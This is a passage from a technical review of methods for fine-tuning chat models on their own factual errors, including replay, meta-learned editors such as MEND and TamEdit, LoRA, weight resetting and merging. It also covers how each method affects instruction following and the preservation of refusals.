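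In biomedicine, InstructReplay beat the runner-up, RAFT, by 24.1 points for SmolLM3, 8.8 for Qwen3 and 12.9 for Phi-4-mini, with the score again being acquisition minus forgetting. All three 95% intervals excluded zero, and Qwen3's came closest, at 1.3 to 16.3. In engineering, InstructReplay beat the runner-up, self-rewriting, by 6.8, 1.7 and 5.2 points respectively, but all three intervals included zero, with Qwen3's running from −5.2 to 8.4. Under a more conservative calculation, none of the six leads was clearly above zero.

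These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. When Shi and colleagues repeated the training three times, self-rewriting beat InstructReplay once, for Qwen3 in engineering, where InstructReplay's average lead shrank to half a point. They had also chosen λ using two of the three engineering settings. The case for replay over rewriting is therefore strong in biomedicine and weaker in engineering, where self-rewriting takes less than half the training time. A developer could use both, since rewriting changes the corrections and replay adds general prompts, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the combination.

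### Why a model's own text disturbs it less

Training on a model's own samples does not at first move the model in any consistent direction, because the average gradient of their log-probability is zero. Training on answers from another source moves it towards their facts, and also towards their wording, length and layout. When the replay experiment used the dataset's answers instead of the model's own, the mathematics solutions stayed the same length but the scores still fell, probably because the model was learning another writer's habits.

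Research on reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just generated, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this advantage mainly to training on the model's current outputs, because a simple reinforcement learning algorithm could resist forgetting as well as a more elaborate one.

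The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference through the two directions of KL divergence. Let P be the target distribution over answers and Q the model's. Supervised fine-tuning corresponds to

KL(P ‖ Q) = average over y from P of [log P(y) − log Q(y)],

and reinforcement learning to

KL(Q ‖ P) = average over y from Q of [log Q(y) − log P(y)].

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the answers in the training data. If a correction reads only "1891", the model learns to answer with the bare number, even though a full sentence with the same date would be just as true. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself, which are mostly full sentences. Rewarding the right date reinforces the sentences that contain 1891, so the date can change while the style stays the same.

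This also limits what reinforcement learning can do with an error set. A model that gives 1891 a probability of 0.05 will produce it about once in 20 attempts. For a fact that Gekhman and colleagues would label Unknown, 170 attempts produced no right answer, so the model would get no reward to learn from. On-policy self-distillation and RAFT avoid the problem by showing the correction to the teacher.

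InstructReplay's saved responses all come from the initial model, and they don't need refreshing because they record the behaviour that the developer wants to keep. *Retaining by Doing* found that models trained on samples drawn only from the initial model still forgot severely, while fresh samples at the start of each pass reduced forgetting. This seems to count against InstructReplay, but the samples in that experiment taught the new task, and they became less typical of the model as it changed.

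### Replaying refusals

Other researchers have replayed refusals while teaching models mathematics, code or other tasks rather than missing facts. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems, with or without 250 of the safety examples. Their best all-round method, DER, adds a penalty on the squared difference between the model's current token scores on the stored examples and its scores before fine-tuning.

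| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered unsafely, standard → DER | Task accuracy, standard → DER |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.0% → 0.5% | 24.8% → 22.0% |
| Film review sentiment | 6.2% → 0.7% | 95.4% → 94.4% |
| Python code | 46.4% → 0.5% | 20.7% → 18.9% |

Few stored examples were necessary. In a harder test, where a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the model gave unsafe answers 3.5% of the time with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250, compared with 76.7% under standard fine-tuning. It also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, 14.4% compared with 1.3%. Alssum and colleagues didn't report this refusal rate for the harmless training data.

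One of their results complicates the claim that a penalty protects only the contexts where it applies. A method called Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples and keeps the model's last internal activations on the new task's prompts close to their earlier values. After training on clean mathematics data with this method, the rate of unsafe answers was only 2.7%. Shi and colleagues' penalty on factual answers also used only the new data, but it barely protected instruction following. The results may differ because constraining activations is stricter than matching output probabilities, and refusals may need less protection than a 190-word formatted reply. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, however, the rate of unsafe answers under Learning without Forgetting jumped to 55.6%.

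In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) distinguished two ways of replaying refusals, which are training the model to produce supplied refusals and keeping its token scores close to the initial model's. They fine-tuned two chat models on code, then German summaries, then science questions. Each stage mixed 5,000 task examples with 500 stored examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The refusals came from a dataset, not from the models. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, then the shares of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused on XSTest and on the harder OR-Bench.

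| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% / 4.8% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 4.8% / 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% / 2.8% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 3.5% / 11.1% |
| + supplied refusals | 1.0% / 28.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 24.9% / 77.2% |
| + match to initial scores | 46.7% / 7.9% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 4.5% / 74.9% |
| + both | 7.1% / 17.3% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 10.5% / 72.3% |

Supplied refusals made both models much safer on harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harder harmless ones. Matching the initial scores kept each model close to its initial behavior, so Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, as it had before any fine-tuning. Matching is better for a developer who wants to correct facts and change nothing else. If the initial model isn't safe enough, it needs safety training in addition to replay.

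Every method scored similarly on the three tasks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the rise in refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests with both signals in two task orders. In those orders, it lowered Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

Task order also mattered. Without replay, training on science questions raised Llama's harmful compliance rate from 5.8% to 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who corrects facts in several rounds should therefore measure refusals after each round.

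Training a model on refusals it wrote itself can also make it refuse harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on self-generated refusals of harmful political requests cut unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. The paper also reports that keeping only the requests the model refused on a single attempt discarded 20% of the pool, and these were the ones it refuses least reliably. Goel and colleagues had the original model write the refusals for their safety data before fine-tuning, and repeated a request under a stricter instruction if the model failed to refuse.

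The natural extension of InstructReplay would add such requests to its 9,600 prompts. The request to sabotage the Port Ansel lamp would be paired with the initial model's refusal, and "How did keepers kill the flame at dawn?" with its ordinary answer. The KL penalty would then apply to both, training the model to keep refusing the first and answering the second. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest this would keep harmlessness near its initial level, but none of these experiments combined replayed refusals with factual corrections.

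## Meta-learning an update that corrects facts and spares other behaviour

A developer using replay has to train the model again on general instructions and refusals with every new batch of corrections. Meta-learning does most of that work in advance. The developer makes many practice corrections, measures how each one affects the model's other behaviour, and uses the results to improve either the model's starting weights or the rule that turns a correction into a weight change. If this works, later corrections need only a quick update on the facts being corrected.

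### The inner and outer loops

Meta-learning puts one training loop inside another. The inner loop makes a correction, and the outer loop improves the way the inner loop makes it. For a chat model, one round could work as follows:

1. The training program copies the model and takes a gradient step on a few corrections, including "The lighthouse at Port Ansel first operated in 1891."
2. It tests the updated copy on a reworded question ("When was the Port Ansel light first lit?"), on general instructions such as a request for a letter in lowercase, and on harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
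3. It adjusts the starting weights or the update rule so that the same inner step would have scored better, then discards the copy and moves on to other corrections.

For a batch of corrections D_i, the inner step is

θ′_i = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_fact(θ; D_i),

where θ stands for the starting weights and α for the step size. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight can have its own step size. The outer loop minimises

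J = mean over i of [ L_reworded(θ′_i) + λ₁ L_instruction(θ′_i) + λ₂ L_safety(θ′_i) ].

These terms resemble those of a fixed weighted loss, and replayed answers can supply the data for the last two. But J evaluates the terms at the weights produced by the correction, rather than at the model's current weights as a weighted loss does.

Methods differ in what the outer loop changes. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which learns the starting weights θ. *Meta-SGD* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) also learns the step sizes. In other methods, the outer loop leaves θ unchanged and trains a small network that rewrites the gradient or reweights the training text.

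### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and

L_fact = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², L_align = ½θ₁².

At the starting weights (0, 0), the factual loss is 2 and the alignment loss is 0. The gradient of the factual loss is (−2, −2), so a step size of 0.5 for both weights moves them to (1, 1). The model has learned the fact, but the alignment loss has risen to 0.5. With a step size of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the same gradient moves them to (0, 2), where both losses are zero.

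The outer loop can find these step sizes by gradient descent. Step sizes a₁ and a₂ lead to the point (2a₁, 2a₂), so with equal weight on the two losses,

J = 2(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² + 2a₁².

At (0.5, 0.5) the gradient of J is (2, 0), so the first outer step lowers a₁. The model then learns the fact only partly, so later steps raise a₂, and the step sizes converge to (0, 1).

Gradient projection would not have prevented the damage from the first equal step, because the gradient of L_align is zero at (0, 0) and projection would have left the step unchanged. In a chat model that already refuses reliably, the alignment gradient is also close to zero. The outer loop detects the harm because it measures the alignment loss after the step.

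Ordinary gradient descent on L_fact + L_align also reaches (0, 2), but with a step size of 0.5 it first goes to (1, 1) and then takes many more steps. In this example, meta-learning therefore finds the same model as a mixed loss in fewer steps, and the developer can reuse the learned update for other corrections.

The example works because changing θ₂ teaches the fact without affecting the alignment loss. Suppose instead that L_align = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²). Every way of fully learning the fact now raises the alignment loss, and even the least harmful solution, (1, 1), raises it to 1. With equal weight on the two losses, the outer loop converges to step sizes of ⅓, which leave a factual loss of about 0.22 and an alignment loss of about 0.44. Changing the weights can lower one loss only by raising the other.

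Learned step sizes can also fail on a new correction. Suppose the step sizes are 0 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, and a new fact depends only on θ₁, with L_fact = ½(θ₁ − 2)². The update never changes θ₁, so the model doesn't learn the correction.

A real chat model has billions of weights, so an update that teaches a date and changes almost nothing else probably exists. InstructReplay came close to this, at least for general abilities. Such updates may become scarcer as corrections accumulate, because each new one must also preserve the facts taught earlier.

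### Second-order gradients

When the outer loop changes the starting weights, it also changes the gradient that the inner step will use. With a single step size α, the chain rule gives

∇_θ J = (I − α∇²L_fact(θ)) ∇J(θ′).

The matrix ∇²L_fact holds the second derivatives of the factual loss, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) explains for MAML in general. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so training programs compute only its product with a vector. This takes an extra backward pass through the network and requires keeping the inner step's intermediate results in memory.

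A common shortcut drops the matrix and uses ∇J(θ′) alone. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes this as treating the inner gradients as constants. In the original MAML experiments on a small image-classification benchmark, the shortcut performed almost as well as the full method and ran about 33% faster. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that the shortcut adds an error to the outer gradient that is harmless only under certain conditions.

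The two-weight example shows the effect this error can have. Both step sizes stay at 0.5, L_align is again ½θ₁², and the outer loop now chooses the starting point. The full gradient moves the start from (0, 0) to (−1, 1), and the correction then adds 1 to each weight, reaching (0, 2). The shortcut changes only θ₁ and moves the start to (−2, 0), where the correction adds 2 to each weight and also reaches (0, 2). Both versions therefore have zero alignment loss after the correction, but before it the loss is 0.5 at (−1, 1) and 2 at (−2, 0).

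Learning the starting weights can therefore make a chat model worse before it receives any correction, so J needs another term that evaluates the starting model. Fixing θ and learning only the update rule avoids the problem. It also makes the derivatives easier to compute, because for one inner step the derivative of J with respect to a weight's step size is minus the product of two ordinary gradients, one taken before the step and one after.

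### MEND: rewriting the gradient

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which keeps the starting weights fixed and trains small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update. It was an early attempt to correct single facts in very large models, where fine-tuning on one example tends to overfit.

The main obstacle is the size of the gradient. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, and a network that maps one such matrix to another would be enormous. But for a single token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix W is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient at its output. MEND's networks therefore take in only u and δ, about 20,000 numbers, and return altered versions ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

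W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ,

with a learned step size α for each layer and a sum over tokens. The networks start out returning u and δ unchanged, so MEND begins as an ordinary fine-tuning step and learns to depart from it.

Each training example contains a correction, a reworded question x′ with the new answer y′, and an unrelated prompt x_loc. The outer loss is

c_edit · [−log p_W̃(y′ | x′)] + KL( p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc) ).

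The edit term rewards the new answer to the reworded question, and the constant c_edit sets its weight. The locality term penalises any change in the model's output on the unrelated prompt, x_loc. If the correction names a new British prime minister, x_loc might be a question about which team Messi plays for. Because the original weights stay fixed, MEND needs no higher-order gradients, and training takes less than a day on one GPU even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

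Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on T5, GPT, BERT and BART models, not on chat models. There were no refusals to preserve, so the locality term protected only unrelated facts and text. A developer could use the same formula with other prompts, replacing the Messi question with a request for a letter or for help sabotaging the Port Ansel lamp. The editor would then learn to avoid changing the model's replies to those requests.

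MEND also has trouble with questions closely related to a correction and with large numbers of corrections. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that model editors tend to fail on questions close to the edited one, such as who the deputy prime minister is after an edit about the prime minister. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell said that many updates to the same weights start to conflict, and that a model taught the name of a new prime minister doesn't necessarily learn who the prime minister's wife is. SERAC, which his group developed after MEND, leaves the weights unchanged, stores corrections in a separate memory and uses a classifier to determine when to apply them. It suits deployments where a lookup on each query is acceptable.

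### CaMeLS: deciding how much each token counts

Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, studied the slightly different problem of teaching a model the contents of a stream of documents. They suspected that during training, many unpredictable but unimportant tokens outweigh the few that state facts. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Next year…", a model may give "Next" a lower probability than "Rishi", and so learn more from "Next".

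Their method, CaMeLS, trains a small language model to give each token a weight w_t. The inner step is

θ′ = θ − α∇ Σ_t w_t ℓ_t(θ),

where ℓ_t is the ordinary loss on token t. The outer loss is the updated model's loss on a question about the document, plus 0.1 times a KL penalty on a passage of general web text. For one inner step, the effect of a token's weight on the outer loss is

∂J/∂w_t = −α ∇ℓ_t(θ) · ∇J(θ′).

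A token's weight rises if a step that makes the token more probable would also lower the outer loss. In a passage about Port Ansel, "1891" would gain weight because it helps answer a question about the lighthouse's date. The trained network gave more weight to many names, nouns and numbers, but the weights depended on context, and weighting tokens by part of speech alone worked less well.

Weights trained by looking only one step ahead could fail over a long stream, so Hu and colleagues trained with up to six inner steps and usually started each round from the previous round's updated model. They used DistilGPT-2, a very small model, both to assign the weights and as the model being updated during training. The procedure fitted on one GPU, although memory use grew with the number of inner steps. The learned weights worked without retraining on the much larger GPT-Neo-2.7B. On streams of roughly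 1,200 to 3,000 texts, the updated models answered questions about the documents substantially better, whereas standard fine-tuning usually gave little or no improvement.

CaMeLS wasn't tested on chat behaviour, and its KL term covers only web text, but its approach could address one cause of lost instruction following. Training on the end-of-turn token in short corrections teaches a chat model to stop early. If the outer loss included requests for letters and worked solutions, and a gradient step on that token made the replies worse, the formula would lower the token's weight, while the year 1891 could keep its full weight.

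But poorly chosen token weights can do harm. DFT scales each token's loss by the probability the model already gives that token. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, it raised accuracy on the new facts by only 2.9 points, compared with 15.2 for standard fine-tuning, and caused slightly more forgetting. DFT would give the year 1891, which has a probability of 0.05, a twentieth of its usual weight. A learned rule could avoid that mistake because its outer loss measures whether the model learned the fact.

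### TamEdit: practising on long sequences

An editor trained on single corrections never encounters the damage that builds up over thousands. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *TamEdit*, presented at ACL 2026, therefore scored the model at the end of a whole sequence of edits. TamEdit works at three levels:

1. For each batch of facts, a small network produces a change ΔW_t to one matrix in the model's fifth layer. The program adjusts this network for three steps so that the model gives the new answers, with a penalty on large changes.
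2. The program adds the changes together over the sequence, giving W_T = W₀ + Σ_t ΔW_t, and keeps a list of every fact it has taught.
3. After the last batch, it tests the model on reworded questions about all those facts and on questions about other subjects whose answers should stay correct. The outer loop then improves the network's starting weights.

The training sequences contained 1 to 100 batches of up to 100 facts each, drawn from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false updates. Tian and colleagues tested the editor on two other collections, teaching the models 8,000 items in 400 batches. The table gives the final results on one of them, ZsRE. The first number in each cell is accuracy on reworded questions, and the second is the share of unrelated questions whose answers did not change.

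| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning selected layers | 16.7% / 8.3% | 33.8% / 42.2% |
| MEND | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 81.5% / 29.1% | 0% / 0% |
| RLEdit | 87.3% / 44.8% | 67.4% / 27.4% |
| TamEdit | 87.6% / 51.4% | 65.4% / 35.3% |

AlphaEdit restricts the directions in which the weights may move, and RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train its editor over sequences of edits. TamEdit preserved more unrelated answers than RLEdit on both models. The 14.81% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain for Llama on ZsRE. The average gain over both models and both collections is 5.2 percentage points. By the paper's definition, nearly half of Llama's unrelated answers on ZsRE still changed, which would be a serious drawback for a developer who wants to change only the incorrect facts.

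MEND's collapse shows how much an editor can depend on the weights it was trained for. Retraining MEND after every three batches didn't help on ZsRE, and on FEVER, the other dataset, it raised Llama's accuracy on the items it was taught only to about 10%.

The best evidence that the outer loss matters comes from a shorter test with 2,000 facts. When Tian and colleagues removed the unrelated questions from the outer loss, Llama preserved 37.7% of its answers to such questions, down from 53.0%. Its accuracy on reworded questions also fell, from 83.4% to 50.2%, so protecting other facts seems to have helped the model keep the new ones.

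*MetaKE* (2026), another editor with two loops, found a much smaller effect. Removing its outer locality term lowered the score for unrelated facts by only 0.79 points and cut the running time by 11%. That term uses only one kind of prompt, the subject's name followed by "is a", to keep the model's description of the subject stable. It offers little protection for questions about other subjects, and even less for letter writing or refusals.

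Tian and colleagues used chat versions of Llama and Mistral but didn't test chat behaviour. They checked for wider damage with MMLU and five language-understanding tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether sentences are grammatical. TamEdit preserved these scores about as well as AlphaEdit and RLEdit. None of the tasks requires a long or formatted response, so the scores are little evidence about instruction following. They leave safety to future work.

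Training the editor took 9.4 hours and 77 GB of memory on one GPU, compared with 1.2 hours and 33 GB for RLEdit. Each edit then takes about 0.55 seconds, so 8,000 edits would take a little over an hour.

### Learning a fact in one gradient step

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, changed the model's starting weights instead of training a separate editor. A language model can usually answer a question when the relevant passage is in its prompt, but often can't after one gradient step on the same passage. Zhang et al. trained Llama 3.2 1B so that its answers after the gradient step would be similar to its answers with the passage in the prompt.

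For a passage c and a question q, the inner step is θ′ = θ − η∇L(c, θ). The outer loss is

KL( p_B(· | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(· | q) ) + λL_LM(θ),

where p_B is a frozen copy of the original model that has the passage in its prompt. The first term is summed over the tokens of that copy's answer. The second is an ordinary language-modelling loss on the starting weights, meant to preserve the model's general abilities before any passage arrives. The teacher resembles the one in on-policy self-distillation, but here the aim is to prepare the model for passages it hasn't yet seen.

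A second version used the correct answers as targets and gave very similar results. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, it raised accuracy after one gradient step from 47.3% to 58.6%. With the passage in the prompt, the original model scored 87.7%, so meta-training closed about a quarter of the gap. Learning only a LoRA adapter and updating that adapter in the inner step reached 72.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller update prevented overfitting, since SQuAD had too little data to train the full method well.

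The benefit faded when the model had to absorb several passages:

| Meta-training | 1 passage | 4 passages | 16 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| One passage at a time | 57.2% | 46.3% | 39.6% |
| Four at a time | 55.1% | 51.5% | 45.6% |
| Sixteen at a time | 55.0% | 47.2% | 46.6% |

With 16 passages, the best version scored only four points higher than the untrained model, and each score has a standard error of up to three points. An error set can contain thousands of facts, so this method would need to scale far better before it could replace ordinary fine-tuning.

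Zhang and colleagues didn't test instruction following or harmlessness, but one of their observations suggests that meta-training can itself change how a model responds. When asked which Scottish city was to get a new gallery, the original model answered "Dundee". After meta-training on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text, the model began a full narrated sentence instead. Meta-training changes the starting weights, so it risks altering a model's style before the model receives any correction, as the encyclopedic text did here.

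The method also needs a lot of memory and compute. For a model with only about a billion parameters, the second-order calculation on 16 examples at a time nearly filled an 80 GB GPU, and most experiments took several hours. A chat model with 70 billion parameters would need many GPUs or an approximation that uses less memory and compute.

### Transfer to errors outside the training data

A meta-learned update is useful only if it works on corrections outside its meta-training data. Results so far conflict. TamEdit's editor learned from CounterFact and also worked on two other datasets, perhaps partly because it keeps adapting to each new batch. Zhang and colleagues found almost no transfer. After meta-training on WikiText and ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD, their model scored 47.8% on SQuAD after one gradient step, against 47.3% without meta-training. Training on both tasks at once gave 48.0%.

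Error sets contain many obscure facts, so an editor meta-trained on well-known people and places may perform worse on the harbour records of Port Ansel. Transfer is also harder because each round of corrections changes the model's weights and the questions it gets wrong. A developer should therefore hold back whole subjects from meta-training, not just individual questions, and test the editor on errors collected after an earlier round of updates.

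The same problem affects the behaviour that the outer loop is meant to protect. If every harmful request in the outer loss concerns weapons, the loss does not directly train the editor to preserve refusals of requests about fraud. Replay has this limitation too, but a developer who finds a gap can add prompts to the replay run, whereas a fixed editor must be retrained in the outer loop.

### No direct comparison on a model's own errors

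Two searches of arXiv found no study that fine-tunes a chat model on its own factual errors and measures factual accuracy, instruction following and harmlessness together. They also found none that compares meta-learning with a mixed objective on those three outcomes. The closest studies each leave out at least one part:

| Study | Chat model at the start | Instruction following | Harmlessness | Meta-learning |
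|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | IFEval | Not tested | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues | No | AlpacaEval | Not tested | No |
| Villegas-Suarez and colleagues | Yes | IFEval | StrongReject | No |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took the most relevant measurements, but they trained on facts the model already had right. The closest training task was in the study by Shi and colleagues, but they didn't select the facts from each model's own errors. None of the seven methods they compared with InstructReplay was meta-learned.

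A direct comparison would give both approaches the same corrections, general instructions and harmful requests. One model would train on the mixed loss, and the other would receive updates from an editor whose outer loss used the same data. The comparison should count the time spent training the editor and run for many rounds, because the editor's benefits could outweigh that time over repeated use.

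For a single large error set, a mixed loss with replay looks like a better choice than meta-learning. InstructReplay prevented most of the forgetting in at most 2.2 GPU-hours, though on smaller models, while TamEdit needed 9.4 hours of training before its first edit. Meta-learning is more useful to a developer who corrects a few facts every day and can't rerun replay each time, provided that the editor keeps working as the model changes.

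## Restricting which weights the correction may change

Replay and meta-learning need prompts that show what the model should keep doing. A developer without such prompts can leave the factual loss unchanged and limit how far, or in which directions, training moves the weights. The developer hopes that a model whose weights have barely changed will behave much as it did before.

### Teaching facts through LoRA

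With LoRA, a frozen weight matrix W₀ becomes

W = W₀ + BA,

where the trained matrix B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is called the rank.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, 2025) trained rank-1 additions to the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts, and asked the model each one with ten different prompts. The model never answered 14,373 of them correctly. They trained it on between 1 and 3,000 of these unknown facts, with ten passes through the data, and then tested it again on all the questions.

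| Unknown facts taught | Learned | Questions answered more / less reliably | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4% / 5.3% | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 2.1% / 24.5% | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 6.0% / 14.8% | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 6.7% / 17.2% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | 9.6% / 19.5% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 22.2% / 23.5% | 57.9% | 29.4% |

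TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of questions that tempt people into false answers. The "learned" column uses the training questions, so the model might do worse on reworded ones. The gains may include improvement on questions about the taught facts, which make up 14% of the test questions in the last row.

The small adapter had room for thousands of facts, but teaching it as few as ten damaged the model's other knowledge. Ten facts did more damage than 100, because the model started overusing a few answers. It gave about half as many distinct answers as before, and "Alençon", the name of a French town, appeared 9,393 times. Zheng and colleagues found much milder forgetting when they taught fewer facts at a time, but the ten-fact result suggests that a smaller error set isn't always safer.

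The model also stopped responding that it couldn't find or verify the answer. It originally gave this response to 3,189 questions, or 15% of the total. After learning one fact, it gave this response to 758, and after ten facts, to none.

Pletenev and colleagues mixed facts the model already knew into the training data. With one known fact for each of the 3,000 new ones, the MMLU score recovered to 62.3%, but the TruthfulQA score fell further, to 25.7%. With ten known facts for each new one, the share of questions answered less reliably fell to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts. *PALoRA* (2026) uses three known facts per new one for the same purpose. When Pletenev and colleagues instead added ten rewordings of each question, the model learned 99% of the new facts, but its MMLU score dropped to 44.1%.

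### Why a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot

A rank-1 addition to a weight matrix has the form baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If a layer receives the input h, the addition changes its output by

b(aᵀh).

As in the associative-memory model, the update shifts the output along *b* for every prompt whose internal vector overlaps with *a*. Because all requests share the chat template, an update meant for a question about a lighthouse can also change the responses to requests for letters or for help with sabotage. Low rank limits how many directions the shift can take without limiting how many prompts it affects.

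The size of the change also poorly predicts its effect. A small change Δ moves the gap between two tokens' scores by about s · Δ, where s holds the gap's sensitivity to each weight. In the lamp example, the refusal token led by 2.9. If the gap's sensitivity to one weight is 300, moving that weight by 0.01 in the wrong direction closes the gap. If its sensitivity to another weight is 0.01, moving that weight by 1 changes the gap by only 0.01. In their accounts of refusal loss, Guo et al. and Springer et al. both assume that refusals are highly sensitive to weight changes in a few directions.

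### Returning the most-changed weights to their old values

A developer can also fine-tune without limits and undo part of the change afterwards. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama-3-8B, a model without chat training, on questions about places. For each weight they computed

relative change = |value after − value before| ÷ |value before|,

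sorted the weights by this figure, and reset the ones at the top of the list. The table gives accuracy on other questions about places after training on 1,920 examples, depending on how well the model knew the training facts beforehand.

| Weights reset | Unknown facts | Partly known facts | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 49.9% | 61.1% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |
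| 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

After training on unknown facts, resetting a fifth of the weights raised accuracy by almost 10 points. It also raised accuracy on subjects other than places from 49.4% to 54.5%.

The gain is less useful for correcting errors than it looks, because resetting a fifth of the weights recovered old knowledge but slightly weakened what the model had newly learned. The model had learned only 16.6% of the unknown training facts before the reset, and this fell to 15.2% afterward.

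Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates add nothing to the model's knowledge. That figure depends on measuring each weight's change relative to its starting value. A weight that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0003 has a relative change of 2, while one that moves from 0.5 to 0.6 has a relative change of 0.2. The weights ranked as most changed may therefore be largely ones that started close to zero and hardly moved in absolute terms.

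The method can also fail abruptly. In the unknown-fact runs, resetting 40% of the weights undid about 96% of the total relative change and left accuracy at 55.4%. Resetting 60% undid about 99% and cut accuracy to 1.5%, possibly because the model had learned the question format only during fine-tuning and lost it again. A chat model can already answer questions before the correction, so it might lose only its corrections. Ye and colleagues didn't test this on a chat model, and they didn't measure instruction following or refusals.

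### Merging the corrected model with the initial one

Merging scales back the whole change instead of removing parts of it. If θ₀ holds the initial weights and θ₁ the corrected ones, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + s(θ₁ − θ₀), with s between 0 and 1.

This can work because fine-tuning often teaches a fact more firmly than necessary. In the lighthouse example, the wrong year, 1874, starts with a lead of ln(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, over 1891. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of 1891 to 0.9 and leaves 1874 at 0.05, giving 1891 a lead of about 2.9. If the gap changes linearly with s, keeping half of the update still leaves 1891 ahead by 0.2. The KL divergence from the initial model on other prompts grows roughly with the square of s, so halving the update cuts that divergence to about a quarter. At s = 0.4, however, 1874 leads again. As s decreases, the model first loses the facts it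 learned less firmly.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, combined merging with a limit on which weights train. They fine-tuned only the feed-forward part of one early layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question got up to six training steps in a row, fewer if its loss fell below a threshold, and the program went through the data five times. They then scaled the change down and, within each matrix, kept only the largest changes. These are the results on ZsRE:

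| Model | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers preserved | CoQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | – | 72.6 | 37.9% |
| LoRA | 73.5% | 5.3% | 69.1 | 31.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 85.1% | 12.7% | 1.4 | 24.1% |
| One layer | 93.3% | 36.7% | 63.6 | 24.4% |
| One layer, then merged | 91.6% | 26.4% | 75.2 | 33.0% |

CoQA measures word overlap with the right answers in conversations about a passage, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. Merging recovered much of the lost performance on both and lowered scores on reworded questions by less than two points. The drop was larger on a set of deliberately false updates, where accuracy on the taught facts fell from 99% to 84%.

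Preserving unrelated facts was harder. On ZsRE, merging lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same, though it raised that share on three other collections. The general tests can be misleading, since LoRA nearly kept its CoQA score while changing about 95% of the unrelated answers. Fu and colleagues also give conflicting results for C-Eval, a Chinese exam test. The merged model scores 79.4% in one table, about the same as the initial model, and 68.4% in another.

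Restricting the update to fewer layers also helped the model learn. In a separate comparison, the model scored 73.3% on reworded questions after training one layer, 63.0% after training three, and 12.6% after training all of them. The learning rate may have been too high for training the whole network, since standard fine-tuning reached 85.1% in the main experiment.

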